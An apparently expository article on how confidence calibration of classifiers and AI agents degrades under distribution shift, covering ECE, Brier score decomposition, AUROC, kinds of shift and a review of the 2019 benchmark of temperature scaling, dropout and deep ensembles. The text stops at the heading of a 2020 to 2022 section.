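# How confidence calibration degrades under distribution shift, and what this means for AI agents

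## What calibration means and how an environment can shift

Confidence calibration is how closely the probabilities a predictor assigns to its outputs match how often those outputs are correct. Meteorologists worked out much of the theory for forecasts of events such as rain, using a score that Glenn Brier published in 1950. Machine learning researchers later applied the idea to image classifiers, then to language models, and now to AI agents, in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as clicking on web pages, calling software tools or editing code, and reading the results. An agent's operator has to decide which runs to accept and which to check, and a confidence attached to each run helps only if it matches how often runs with that confidence succeed.

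Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build or check a predictor and the data it encounters in use. Agents encounter it often because site owners redesign pages and vendors rewrite tools. A predictor is calibrated with respect to a particular population of cases, so it can lose its calibration when that population changes, even if the predictor itself does not.

Confidence here means a number between 0 and 1 offered as the chance that an answer, an action or a whole run is correct. Write $c$ for the confidence and $Y$ for the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, define a calibrated confidence by the condition

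$$P(Y=1 \mid c=p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that the predictor uses. Of the runs given 0.8, about 80% should succeed. The condition is about groups of runs, so one failure at 0.8 proves nothing.

### Expected calibration error

Suppose an agent attempts ten bookings on a company's website and gives a confidence for each. Ten attempts are far too few to judge a real agent, but they are enough to show the arithmetic.

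| Confidence | Runs | Successes | Success rate | Confidence minus success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.20 |

The mean confidence is 0.56 and half the runs succeed, so the calibration gap (mean confidence minus success rate) is +0.06, which is mild overconfidence. That figure is flattering, because the underconfidence at 0.4 cancels part of the overconfidence elsewhere. Expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents cancellation between groups. The evaluator sorts the $n$ runs into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between success rate and mean confidence in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin $b$ by its number of runs $n_b$:

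$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\bigr|$$

For the ten runs this is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.14.

The table has one bin for each confidence value. Real predictors produce many different values, so someone has to choose how to group them into bins, and that choice affects ECE. If the 0.4 runs and the 0.2 runs share a bin, their mean confidence is one third and two of the six succeed, so the errors cancel exactly. ECE drops from 0.14 to 0.06 although the agent has not changed. Lin and colleagues note that the number of bins, and whether they have equal widths or equal numbers of predictions, can change which method ranks best. Small differences in ECE between two papers that bin differently are therefore not very informative.

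A more basic weakness of ECE is that it can give a perfect score to a forecast that doesn't help an operator decide which run to check. If all ten confidences were 0.5, the overall success rate (the "base rate"), all the runs would fall into one bin and half of them would succeed. ECE would be zero, which means perfect calibration, but every run would have the same confidence. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) traces this weakness to ECE not being a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster cannot expect a better score by reporting something other than its best estimate.

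### The Brier score

The Brier score is proper. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - Y_i)^2$$

Among the four runs at 0.9, each success adds 0.01 to the sum and the one failure adds 0.81. The sum over all ten runs is 1.96, so the score is 0.196. The constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25, which is worse, even though it is perfectly calibrated and the agent's forecasts are not.

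Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed in 1973 why this happens, by splitting the score into three parts. Let $\bar{c}_k$ be the confidence in group $k$, $\bar{Y}_k$ the success rate there, and $\bar{Y}$ the overall success rate. Then

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar{c}_k-\bar{Y}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar{Y}_k-\bar{Y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{Y}(1-\bar{Y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

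Reliability is squared calibration error, so lower is better, despite the name. For the ten runs it is 0.021. Resolution is the spread of the groups' success rates around the overall rate. It is 0.075 here, and higher is better because it means the predictor separates likely successes from likely failures. Uncertainty depends only on how often the agent succeeds, and is 0.25 at a 50% success rate. The Brier score is therefore 0.021 − 0.075 + 0.25 = 0.196.

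The uncertainty part equals the score from always forecasting the base rate, so it is the natural benchmark. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains that a useful forecast must score below it, which means that resolution must exceed reliability. For example, *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, 2008) reports that forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal scored 0.19 over 4,928 events, against 0.25 for always forecasting 0.5.

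The benchmark changes with the environment, which affects any comparison across a shift. On a site where an agent succeeds 90% of the time, a constant confidence of 0.9 scores 0.09 but doesn't help tell which runs will succeed. Raw Brier scores from an easy site and a hard one are therefore a poor guide to which confidence was better. The three-part split also depends on how runs are binned. Stephenson and colleagues prove that the parts sum to the Brier score only when all runs in a bin have the same confidence. Merging the 0.4 and 0.2 runs into one bin makes the parts sum to 0.217 instead of 0.196, and two further terms for variation within bins account for the difference.

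The forecast specialists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle but cannot improve resolution. With hindsight, an operator could relabel 0.9 as 0.75, 0.4 as 0.5 and 0.2 as 0. This would reduce the reliability term to zero and the Brier score to 0.175, but the failed run that had 0.9 would still have the same confidence as the three successes that had 0.9. A calibrator is a function fitted on labelled cases to do this relabelling. A simple example is temperature scaling, which divides a model's output scores by one fitted number. A deep ensemble, by contrast, changes the underlying predictions because it averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks.

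### Ranking without calibration

Sometimes an operator needs only an order, for instance to decide which runs a human reviewer should see first. The usual measure of ordering is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the form that handles ties, with $c^+$ for the confidence of a success and $c^-$ for that of a failure:

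$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^+ = c^-)$$

The ten runs contain five successes and five failures, which make 25 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher confidence in 16 pairs, the two tie in 7, and the failure has the higher confidence in 2. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (16 + 3.5) / 25 = 0.78. A constant forecast ties every pair and gets 0.5, and perfect separation gets 1.

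AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If a different model gave the same ten runs confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 instead of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2, every pairwise comparison would come out the same. AUROC would still be 0.78, but ECE would rise to 0.456.

| Confidences for the three groups | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.4, 0.2 (original) | 0.14 | 0.021 | 0.075 | 0.196 | 0.78 |
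| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (base rate) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 (inflated) | 0.456 | 0.266 | 0.075 | 0.441 | 0.78 |
| 0.75, 0.5, 0 (relabelled with hindsight) | 0 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.78 |

Inflated confidence does practical harm when an operator relies on a threshold. An operator who accepts every run above 0.8 without review would accept four of the original runs, including one failure. With the inflated numbers, the same rule would accept all ten, including five failures. Confidence can also be too low. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes a model whose confidence never exceeds 0.001, even though its AUROC is a perfect 1.

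*Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that the pattern in the table holds in general. Any strictly increasing relabelling of confidence leaves AUROC unchanged but can raise or lower the Brier score. A relabelling that merges different values can change AUROC because it creates new ties.

### Kinds of shift

Let $X$ stand for everything an agent encounters in a task: the instruction, the pages, the tool descriptions. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$. Like much of the literature, it follows the classification in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), which distinguishes kinds of shift by what stays fixed.

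Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of success on any given input stays the same. One example is a tool update that changes wording but not function. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) renames and reorders tool parameters, rewrites descriptions in the style of marketing copy or outdated documentation, and adds distractor tools, all without changing the tools' meaning. These changes were designed for the experiment rather than sampled from vendors' update logs, so they model the type of change but not its real frequency. *WebPageBench* (2026) does something similar for websites. Its mock sites can swap a single interface control while the prompt and success conditions stay fixed, so any difference in success rate comes from the control.

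Under label shift, the overall success rate changes, but successful cases still look the way successful cases did, and likewise for failures. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, recommends assuming label shift when the outcome causes the inputs, as diseases cause symptoms. For example, a predictor might read the test output from a coding agent's patch and estimate whether the patch is correct. Correct and incorrect patches produce different kinds of output. If the agent moves to a repository with harder bugs, fewer of its patches are correct, but the correct ones produce the same kind of output as before.

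The ten runs show what label shift does to confidence. Three of the five successes had 0.9, and so did one of the five failures. If the success rate falls from 50% to 20% and those proportions hold, Bayes' theorem gives the new success rate at 0.9:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.2} \approx 0.43$$

It was 0.75. AUROC remains exactly 0.78 because it compares successes with failures, regardless of how many there are of each. Whenever tasks get harder in this way, confidence still ranks successes against failures as well as before, but it is no longer calibrated.

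Concept shift means that the same input now leads to a different outcome. GitHub, the code-hosting company, publishes a server that lets agents operate its site through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. In version 1.4.0 the command to create a repository makes a private one if the caller leaves out the privacy setting. Earlier, the same call made a public one. An agent asked for a public repository that sends the old call will now fail, with no visible difference in the call. (An agent that rereads the tool description has a changed input to work from, since the description states the new default.)

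Concept shift on websites also distorts measurements of calibration. *WebFovea* (2026), a project on agents that browse live sites, examined 100 tasks and found 13 whose reference answer no longer matched the site, because the data had been updated or the reference used a different definition of the quantity. In such cases the grader marks an agent wrong even if it reads the current page correctly, which makes the agent look more overconfident than it is.

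Domain shift is a move to another subject, source or setting, and it usually mixes several of these changes. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions modelled on different eras of web design. The goals and data stayed the same across versions, but the layout, code, search behaviour and steps needed to finish a task changed. They trained a small open model, Qwen-3 4B, on runs from version 1. It completed 23.0% of tasks on that version, then 19.1%, 16.5%, 15.2% and 9.7% on versions 2 to 5, and 12.9% on version 6. The experiment didn't measure confidence, but a predictor that gave every task a confidence of 0.23 would have no calibration gap on version 1 and a gap of about +0.13 on version 5.

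Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift or global drift, and researchers who study data streams often use "concept drift" for any kind of change.

*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. In the ten-run example, after the success rate drops to 20%, an operator who sees confidences but no outcomes would notice that 28% of runs now get 0.9, down from 40%, and that 32% get 0.2, up from 20%. If this is label shift, runs at 0.9 succeed 43% of the time. But the same confidences could come from a covariate shift in which runs at 0.9 still succeed 75% of the time and the overall success rate is 41%. The operator would have to check some outcomes to tell which shift had occurred.

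### How covariate shift alone breaks calibration

That second reading assumes that all runs with the same confidence have the same chance of success, which is usually not true.

Take an agent that gives 0.9 on two sorts of page. On familiar pages it succeeds 95% of the time, on odd ones 55%. In testing, familiar pages made up 87.5% of the runs at 0.9, and the success rate at that confidence was

$$0.875 \times 0.95 + 0.125 \times 0.55 = 0.90$$

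The confidence is calibrated. Now the operator sends the agent to a set of sites where half the runs at 0.9 involve odd pages:

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.55 = 0.75$$

The agent's accuracy and confidence on each type of page are unchanged, but the new mix of pages makes it overconfident by 0.15 overall. An ECE computed on the original mix would not have revealed this risk, because the calibration errors on the two types of page cancelled out at 0.9 confidence.

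In general, the success rate at a confidence $p$ is an average over all the inputs that receive it:

$$P(Y=1 \mid c=p) = \sum_x P(Y=1 \mid x)\,P(x \mid c=p)$$

Covariate shift does not change $P(Y=1 \mid x)$, but it changes the weights $P(x \mid c=p)$. The model becomes overconfident if weight moves towards inputs that are harder than their confidence suggests, and underconfident if it moves towards easier ones. Pampari and Ermon (2020) constructed a case of underconfidence in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*. They trained a small network on points from one cloud of data and corrected its probabilities on held-out points from the same cloud. Of the points in that cloud given a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, between 70% and 80% were positive. In a second cloud, with the same relationship between inputs and outcomes, nearly 100% of the points in that range were positive. Their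 plots also showed that correcting the network on the old data could leave it worse calibrated on the new data than not correcting it.

Reweighting the inputs does not affect calibration when the confidence equals the true chance of success for every input, because every term in the average is then $p$. This is a far stronger property than calibration, which only requires the average to equal $p$.

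It is also more than necessary. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) proves the exact condition: under covariate shift, the success rate at each confidence stays the same if and only if the average true probability among inputs with that confidence stays the same. Their example has one input, $x$, which clusters around −0.5 before the shift and around +0.5 after it. The classifier's probability is $1 - 0.25x^2$ and the true probability is $1 - 0.5|x|$. Each confidence is shared by $x$ and $-x$, which have the same true probability, so the shift doesn't change the success rate at any confidence. The classifier is equally wrong at $x$ and $-x$. At $x = \pm 1$, for example, it gives 0.75 when the true probability is 0.5.

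Multicalibration requires confidence to be calibrated within many subgroups at once, which is stricter than calibration on average but less strict than correctness on every input. The agent above would have stayed calibrated under any mix of pages if its confidence had been 0.95 on familiar pages and 0.55 on odd ones. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends this to a range of covariate shifts, provided that the functions defining the subgroups can closely approximate the density ratio, meaning how much more or less common each input has become (corrections for a known shift reweight old data by the same ratio). Whoever chooses those functions must therefore anticipate, at least roughly, how the new environment will differ. The method also works only for kinds of input that appeared in the old data, even if rarely, because that data provides no check on the agent's confidence for a kind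 of page it never contained.

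## 2017 to 2019: which uncertainty methods held up when images, text and click data shifted

The first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift appeared in 2019. It used classifiers, which are networks that choose one label from a fixed list. A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The highest probability is the classifier's confidence.

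In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks were well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that this was no longer true. They trained LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, and a much newer 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet had an ECE of 4.9%. The ResNet classified more photographs correctly, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.5%. Most of the networks they tested on other image and text datasets had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

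Deeper networks, wider networks and networks trained with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights) were worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues suggest a mechanism, though they do not claim to have shown causation. Training usually minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Once a large network labels nearly every training example correctly, it can still reduce this loss by becoming more confident about those examples. In one training run on CIFAR-100, the error rate on test photographs fell from 29% to 27% while the negative log-likelihood on the same photographs rose.

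Their remedy was temperature scaling. With logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the $K$ labels, the corrected confidence is

$$\hat q = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is a single positive number, chosen to minimise the negative log-likelihood on held-out examples. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. If a network gives a photograph logits of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for ship, its confidence in "cat" is 0.94 at $T=1$ and 0.74 at $T=2$. Changing $T$ never changes the order of the labels, so accuracy stays the same.

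Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, reduced the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes) from 5.5% to 1.9%. More flexible corrections did no better on images. Matrix scaling, which fits a full linear transformation of the logits, overfitted the held-out data and raised the CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 25.5%. Temperature scaling also takes a fraction of a second to fit, which helped make it the standard correction.

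Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, held-out and test data all came from the same distribution, and their experiments followed that assumption. The ECE of 1.3% therefore measures calibration on new photographs from the same source as the training data.

### Methods that average several predictions

Temperature scaling corrects the output of one network, while several other methods average different predictions for the same input. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well but can disagree about inputs unlike that data, and a single network gives only one setting's prediction. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates the danger of relying on one setting with a classifier that assigns a probability of 1 to a point far from its training data because it has extrapolated one curve.

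A Bayesian would average over all settings of the weights $w$, each weighted by its probability given the training data. For a neural network this average is too hard to compute, so practical methods use a small number $k$ of settings:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p(y \mid x, w_i)$$

The methods differ in how they obtain the $w_i$.

**Monte Carlo dropout.** Dropout sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero during training to reduce overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani keep it on during prediction, run the same input through the network $k$ times with different units set to zero, and average the results. This method works with any network trained with dropout, without retraining.

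**Variational inference.** Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, learn a mean and a spread for every weight instead of a single value. If $\theta$ denotes these means and spreads and $\mathcal{D}$ the training data, training minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(w\mid\theta)\,\|\,P(w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(w\mid\theta)}\big[\log P(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\big]$$

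The first term measures how much the learned distribution $q$ differs from a prior distribution chosen in advance. The second rewards weights that explain the data. To make a prediction, the method draws $k$ sets of weights from $q$ and averages the resulting outputs.

**Deep ensembles.** In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several networks of the same kind, each with different random starting weights and a different random order of examples, and average their probabilities. They recommend five networks, each trained on the full training set. Giving each network a random resample, as older ensemble methods do, made results worse, and they point out that a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. On ImageNet, the error rate was 22.2% for a single network, 19.1% for five together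 and 18.7% for ten.

In an early test on unfamiliar data, researchers showed letters to networks trained on handwritten digits. Networks using Monte Carlo dropout still classified some letters as digits with high confidence. An ensemble of networks became less certain about the letters as it grew.

**Last-layer versions** apply dropout or variational inference only to the final layer, so the rest of the network has to run just once per input.

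The costs below follow a table by Ovadia and colleagues, with $k$ again the number of predictions averaged.

| Method | Computation per prediction | Storage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | one full pass | one network |
| Temperature scaling | one full pass | one network |
| Monte Carlo dropout | $k$ full passes | one network |
| Variational inference | $k$ full passes | two networks' worth |
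| Last-layer dropout | one full pass, then $k-1$ repeats of the last layer | one network |
| Last-layer variational inference | one full pass, then $k-1$ repeats of the last layer | one network plus a second last layer |
| Deep ensemble | $k$ full passes | $k$ networks |

A deep ensemble also needs $k$ training runs, while dropout needs one. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) say in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that training with variational inference takes about twice as much compute as training a plain network.

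### Corrupted digits and photographs

Ovadia and colleagues tuned all these methods and fitted the temperature on unshifted data, then tested them on increasingly shifted data. Their ensembles averaged predictions from ten models, while dropout and variational inference averaged 300 predictions per image on digits and 128 on photographs. Ensembles were therefore among the averaging methods in this comparison that needed less computation at prediction time, although they needed by far the most to train.

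The first tests used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, rotated or slid sideways by increasing amounts. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for all methods, but their Brier scores diverged. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on unshifted digits but clearly the best Brier score under strong shift, because it was confidently wrong much less often. Temperature scaling had a worse Brier score on shifted digits than nearly every other method except the plain network.

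Results on MNIST were a poor guide to results on the other datasets. Ovadia and colleagues next tested a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They applied 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each, which produced 80 damaged versions of each test set with the correct labels unchanged.

The table gives the 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile of each method's ECE across these damaged test sets. The last column is for Criteo, a dataset of advertisement clicks with a different kind of shift.

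| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | 0.057 / 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.057 / 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.041 / 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 / 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.031 / 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.055 / 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 / 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.017 / 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.043 / 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 / 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.022 / 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.044 / 0.100 / 0.141 |
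| Variational inference | 0.029 / 0.064 / 0.187 | no result | 0.254 / 0.254 / 0.254 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 / 0.136 / 0.292 | 0.034 / 0.071 / 0.123 | 0.052 / 0.100 / 0.136 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.058 / 0.135 / 0.275 | 0.065 / 0.106 / 0.148 | 0.066 / 0.127 / 0.162 |

Temperature scaling still reduced calibration error on damaged photographs, but by a smaller proportion where the error was larger. On CIFAR-10, it removed about 60% of the plain network's expected calibration error (ECE) at the median and less than 40% at the 75th percentile. On ImageNet, it removed about 30% at the median and 20% at the 75th percentile.

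The ensemble's advantage was largest under severe corruption. Its 75th-percentile ECE on ImageNet was 0.053, about a third of the plain network's and less than half of temperature scaling's. On CIFAR-10, dropout and temperature scaling were both better calibrated than the ensemble under mild corruption (the 25th percentile), and dropout was still slightly better at the median. An engineer who compared the methods only on mildly corrupted images would probably have chosen one that takes less compute than an ensemble.

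No method kept its calibration. The ensemble's expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10 was more than three times as high at the 75th percentile as at the 25th.

Ranking the methods by Brier score changes their order in places. The scores below are for the 75th percentile. Each score is the sum of squared errors over all labels, so it can be as high as 2 and is not comparable with Brier scores computed from a single confidence value.

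| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Criteo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | 0.747 | 0.914 | 0.409 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.670 | 0.899 | 0.416 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.633 | 0.922 | 0.393 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.572 | 0.835 | 0.395 |
| Variational inference | 0.604 | no result | 0.512 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.728 | 0.896 | 0.403 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.732 | 0.938 | 0.421 |

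On ImageNet, dropout's confidence matched its accuracy much more closely than the plain network's did (an ECE of 0.109 against 0.164). Its Brier score was slightly worse, so its predictions were apparently less informative overall.

Variational inference came second to the ensemble on CIFAR-10 by Brier score, though not by ECE. To get that result, Ovadia and colleagues made only one layer in each block of the network probabilistic, removed the normalization layers and carefully tuned the starting values. They could not get the method to work well on ImageNet, so that column has no result for it.

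The last-layer versions were disappointing on CIFAR-10, where last-layer dropout had a slightly higher 75th-percentile ECE than the plain network. They add uncertainty about how the network turns its internal features into a label but treat the features themselves as certain, which is a poor assumption if blur or noise has damaged them.

### Unfamiliar text and bacteria

Ovadia and colleagues used two of the datasets to test a harsher shift, in which the correct class was not one the network could choose. For 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts in 20 categories, they trained a small text network on ten categories, then tested it on posts from the other ten and on sentences from an unrelated collection, the One Billion Word Benchmark. For the genomics test, they trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then added sequences from 60 other classes.

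If an input belongs to none of the classes a classifier was trained on, any prediction is wrong, so a calibrated confidence would be zero. A classifier with ten labels can't go that low, because its highest probability is always at least 0.1. Ovadia and colleagues therefore checked whether confidence fell on these unfamiliar inputs, and how accurate the confident predictions were when familiar and unfamiliar inputs were mixed.

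The ensemble did best on both datasets. On the newsgroup posts, it was the only method whose uncertainty was consistently higher for unfamiliar categories than for familiar ones. Temperature scaling did not noticeably increase uncertainty there, and both last-layer methods made more confident errors than the plain network.

On the bacteria the ranking was ensemble, then dropout, then temperature scaling, with the remaining methods behind. But "best" was still not good enough to rely on. Of the predictions to which the best method gave a confidence of at least 0.9, fewer than 65% were correct. Someone who accepted all of these without checking would have accepted an error more than a third of the time. (The exact figure depends on the proportion of unfamiliar bacteria in the mixture.)

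Temperature scaling did well in one test of this type, in which the CIFAR-10 networks received photographs of house numbers. The temperature-scaled network spread its probabilities most evenly over the ten labels. This is a modest success, because a temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities for every input, familiar or not.

### Clicks on advertisements

Criteo, an advertising company, released a dataset for predicting whether someone will click on an ad. Ovadia and colleagues used 37 million examples, each with 13 numerical features and 26 categorical ones. To create shift, they replaced categories with random ones, raising the probability of replacement in steps. This roughly imitates categories that appear and disappear over time.

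A random category carries no information about the click, so the same visible features now imply a different chance of a click. The data therefore has concept shift as well as covariate shift, and the best possible forecasts move closer to the overall click rate. Blurring a photograph of a cat, by contrast, does not change its correct label.

Here temperature scaling did worse than no correction. Its ECE at the 75th percentile was 0.149, compared with 0.135 for the plain network. Its ECE was also worse at the median and the 25th percentile, as was its Brier score. A likely explanation is that the fitted temperature was below 1. If the plain network was slightly underconfident on the held-out data, the correction would have made its probabilities more extreme, adding to the overconfidence that the shift then caused.

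Dropout had the best ECE at the median and the 75th percentile. The ensemble's 75th-percentile ECE of 0.141 was worse than the plain network's, although its Brier score was better. The ensemble had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, but dropout overtook it when more than 60% of the categories were random. Variational inference failed completely. Its scores were the same at every percentile and matched those of a network that always forecasts "no click" with near certainty.

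About a quarter of the examples were clicks. Ignoring the features and always forecasting that base rate would score about 0.38 on this version of the Brier score, where lower is better. At the median level of shift, the ensemble (0.366) and dropout (0.373) did slightly better than that, while the plain network (0.385) and temperature scaling (0.391) did slightly worse. At the 75th percentile, every method did worse than the constant forecast, which mattered more than the choice of method.

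### Why separately trained networks help

Temperature scaling applies the same conversion from logits to confidence to every input. In the earlier example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 became a confidence of 0.74. Suppose that 74% of the clear photographs with those logits show cats, but only half of the blurred ones do. The blurred photographs still get 0.74, so the network is overconfident about them by 0.24. Its confidence falls on blurred photographs only if their logits move closer together, and the fitting procedure doesn't ensure that they move by the right amount. A higher temperature would correct the blurred photographs but make the network underconfident about the clear ones, and finding that temperature would require labelled blurred photographs.

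An ensemble can respond to each photograph separately. Take five networks that each give 0.94 to their first choice. On a clear photograph all five choose "cat", and the average is 0.94. On a blurred one, three choose "cat" and two choose "dog". Each of the two that choose "dog" gives "cat" about 0.05, so the average for "cat" is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.94 + 2 \times 0.05}{5} \approx 0.58$$

The ensemble's confidence has dropped from 0.94 to 0.58, although the confidence of each individual network has not fallen. This drop did not require any labeled blurred photographs.

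When an ensemble averages its members' predictions, its confidence in its top label is never higher than the members' average confidence in their own top labels. This helps when the members are overconfident, as they usually are under shift. If they are already well calibrated, averaging may make the ensemble underconfident, which could be why it had no lead on mildly damaged CIFAR-10 photographs.

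For the Brier score the benefit is a mathematical certainty. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, derive the relation for any single input:

$$\text{BS}(\text{ensemble}) = \text{average BS of the members} - \text{variance of their predictions}$$

If the blurred photograph shows a cat, the five networks have an average Brier score of 0.72, and the ensemble scores 0.34. An ensemble's Brier score is never worse than the average of its members' scores, on shifted or unshifted data. This fits the finding that the ensemble had a better Brier score than the plain network at all three percentiles on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Criteo. ECE has no such guarantee, so the ensemble could have a worse ECE than the plain network on Criteo despite its better Brier score.

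How the members of an ensemble are produced also matters, because if they all make the same mistake with the same confidence, the variance is zero and averaging changes nothing. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) measured how much predictions varied under several ways of producing them. Networks trained from different random starts often disagreed, but versions made by perturbing one trained network, including by dropout, stayed close to its original predictions even when their weights were far apart.

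On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the separately trained networks disagreed most, and their lead grew as the corruption got worse. Fort and colleagues also tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on photographs of house numbers. Their measure of disagreement was 0.384 for separately trained networks and 0.034 for networks whose weights they drew from a bell curve around a single solution, with a separate spread for each weight. Variational inference commonly uses this form of distribution, which helps explain why it tends to miss the alternative solutions that separate training finds.

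### What the double-width test rules out

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether a ten-member ensemble does better only because it has ten times as many weights as one network. They doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks on CIFAR-10. Under medium and strong corruption, the wider networks were no more accurate and no better calibrated than the originals.

This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that any substantial increase in size would have done the same, but a still larger or better-chosen network might have. Doubling the filters doubles both the inputs and the outputs of most layers, so it roughly quadruples their weights, well short of a tenfold increase.

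Abe and colleagues later found single networks that matched an ensemble. An ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs that other researchers had collected by the same procedure. One much wider network had the same scores. They also questioned whether disagreement among an ensemble's members is a special signal of unfamiliar data. Among inputs on which the members were individually about equally uncertain, they disagreed about as much on familiar data as on shifted data. So disagreement does rise under shift, but mostly on inputs where single networks are already less certain. These results weaken the case that an ensemble detects something no single network could, though they don't contradict the finding that separate training produces more varied predictions than dropout.

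Ensembles can be smaller, and so need less computation, than those in the ten-member experiments. Ovadia and colleagues tested ensembles of up to 50 networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. Dropout and full variational inference also gained little from more than five samples.

### How far the 2019 ranking can be trusted

Gillis and Trappenberg still rate deep ensembles in the top group for calibration, with dropout and variational inference a level below. They consider corrections such as temperature scaling effective only on data similar to the data used to fit them. They caution that much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes with several times the training compute, so a fair comparison should give each method the same amount. They also caution that the advantage narrows when the individual networks are properly calibrated first. The 2019 benchmark compared ensembles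 of uncorrected networks with a single corrected one, and did not equalise training compute.

The networks were small even for their time. The text classifier had one recurrent layer with 32 units, and the CIFAR-10 network had 20 layers. Larger networks trained on far more data came soon after, and some were better calibrated without any correction.

The shifts were mostly artificial. A program applied each corruption to a whole test set at a fixed intensity, and the percentiles count all 80 versions equally. Severe corruption may be more common than that in a real application, or much rarer. If it is much rarer, the ensemble's large lead at the 75th percentile would matter less. The Criteo results are a more specific reason for caution. Of the tests with ECE figures, Criteo was the only one in which the shift changed what the inputs implied about the outcome. It was also the only one in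 which temperature scaling did harm and the ensemble lost its lead on ECE.

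## 2020 to 2022: whether larger pretrained models solved the problem

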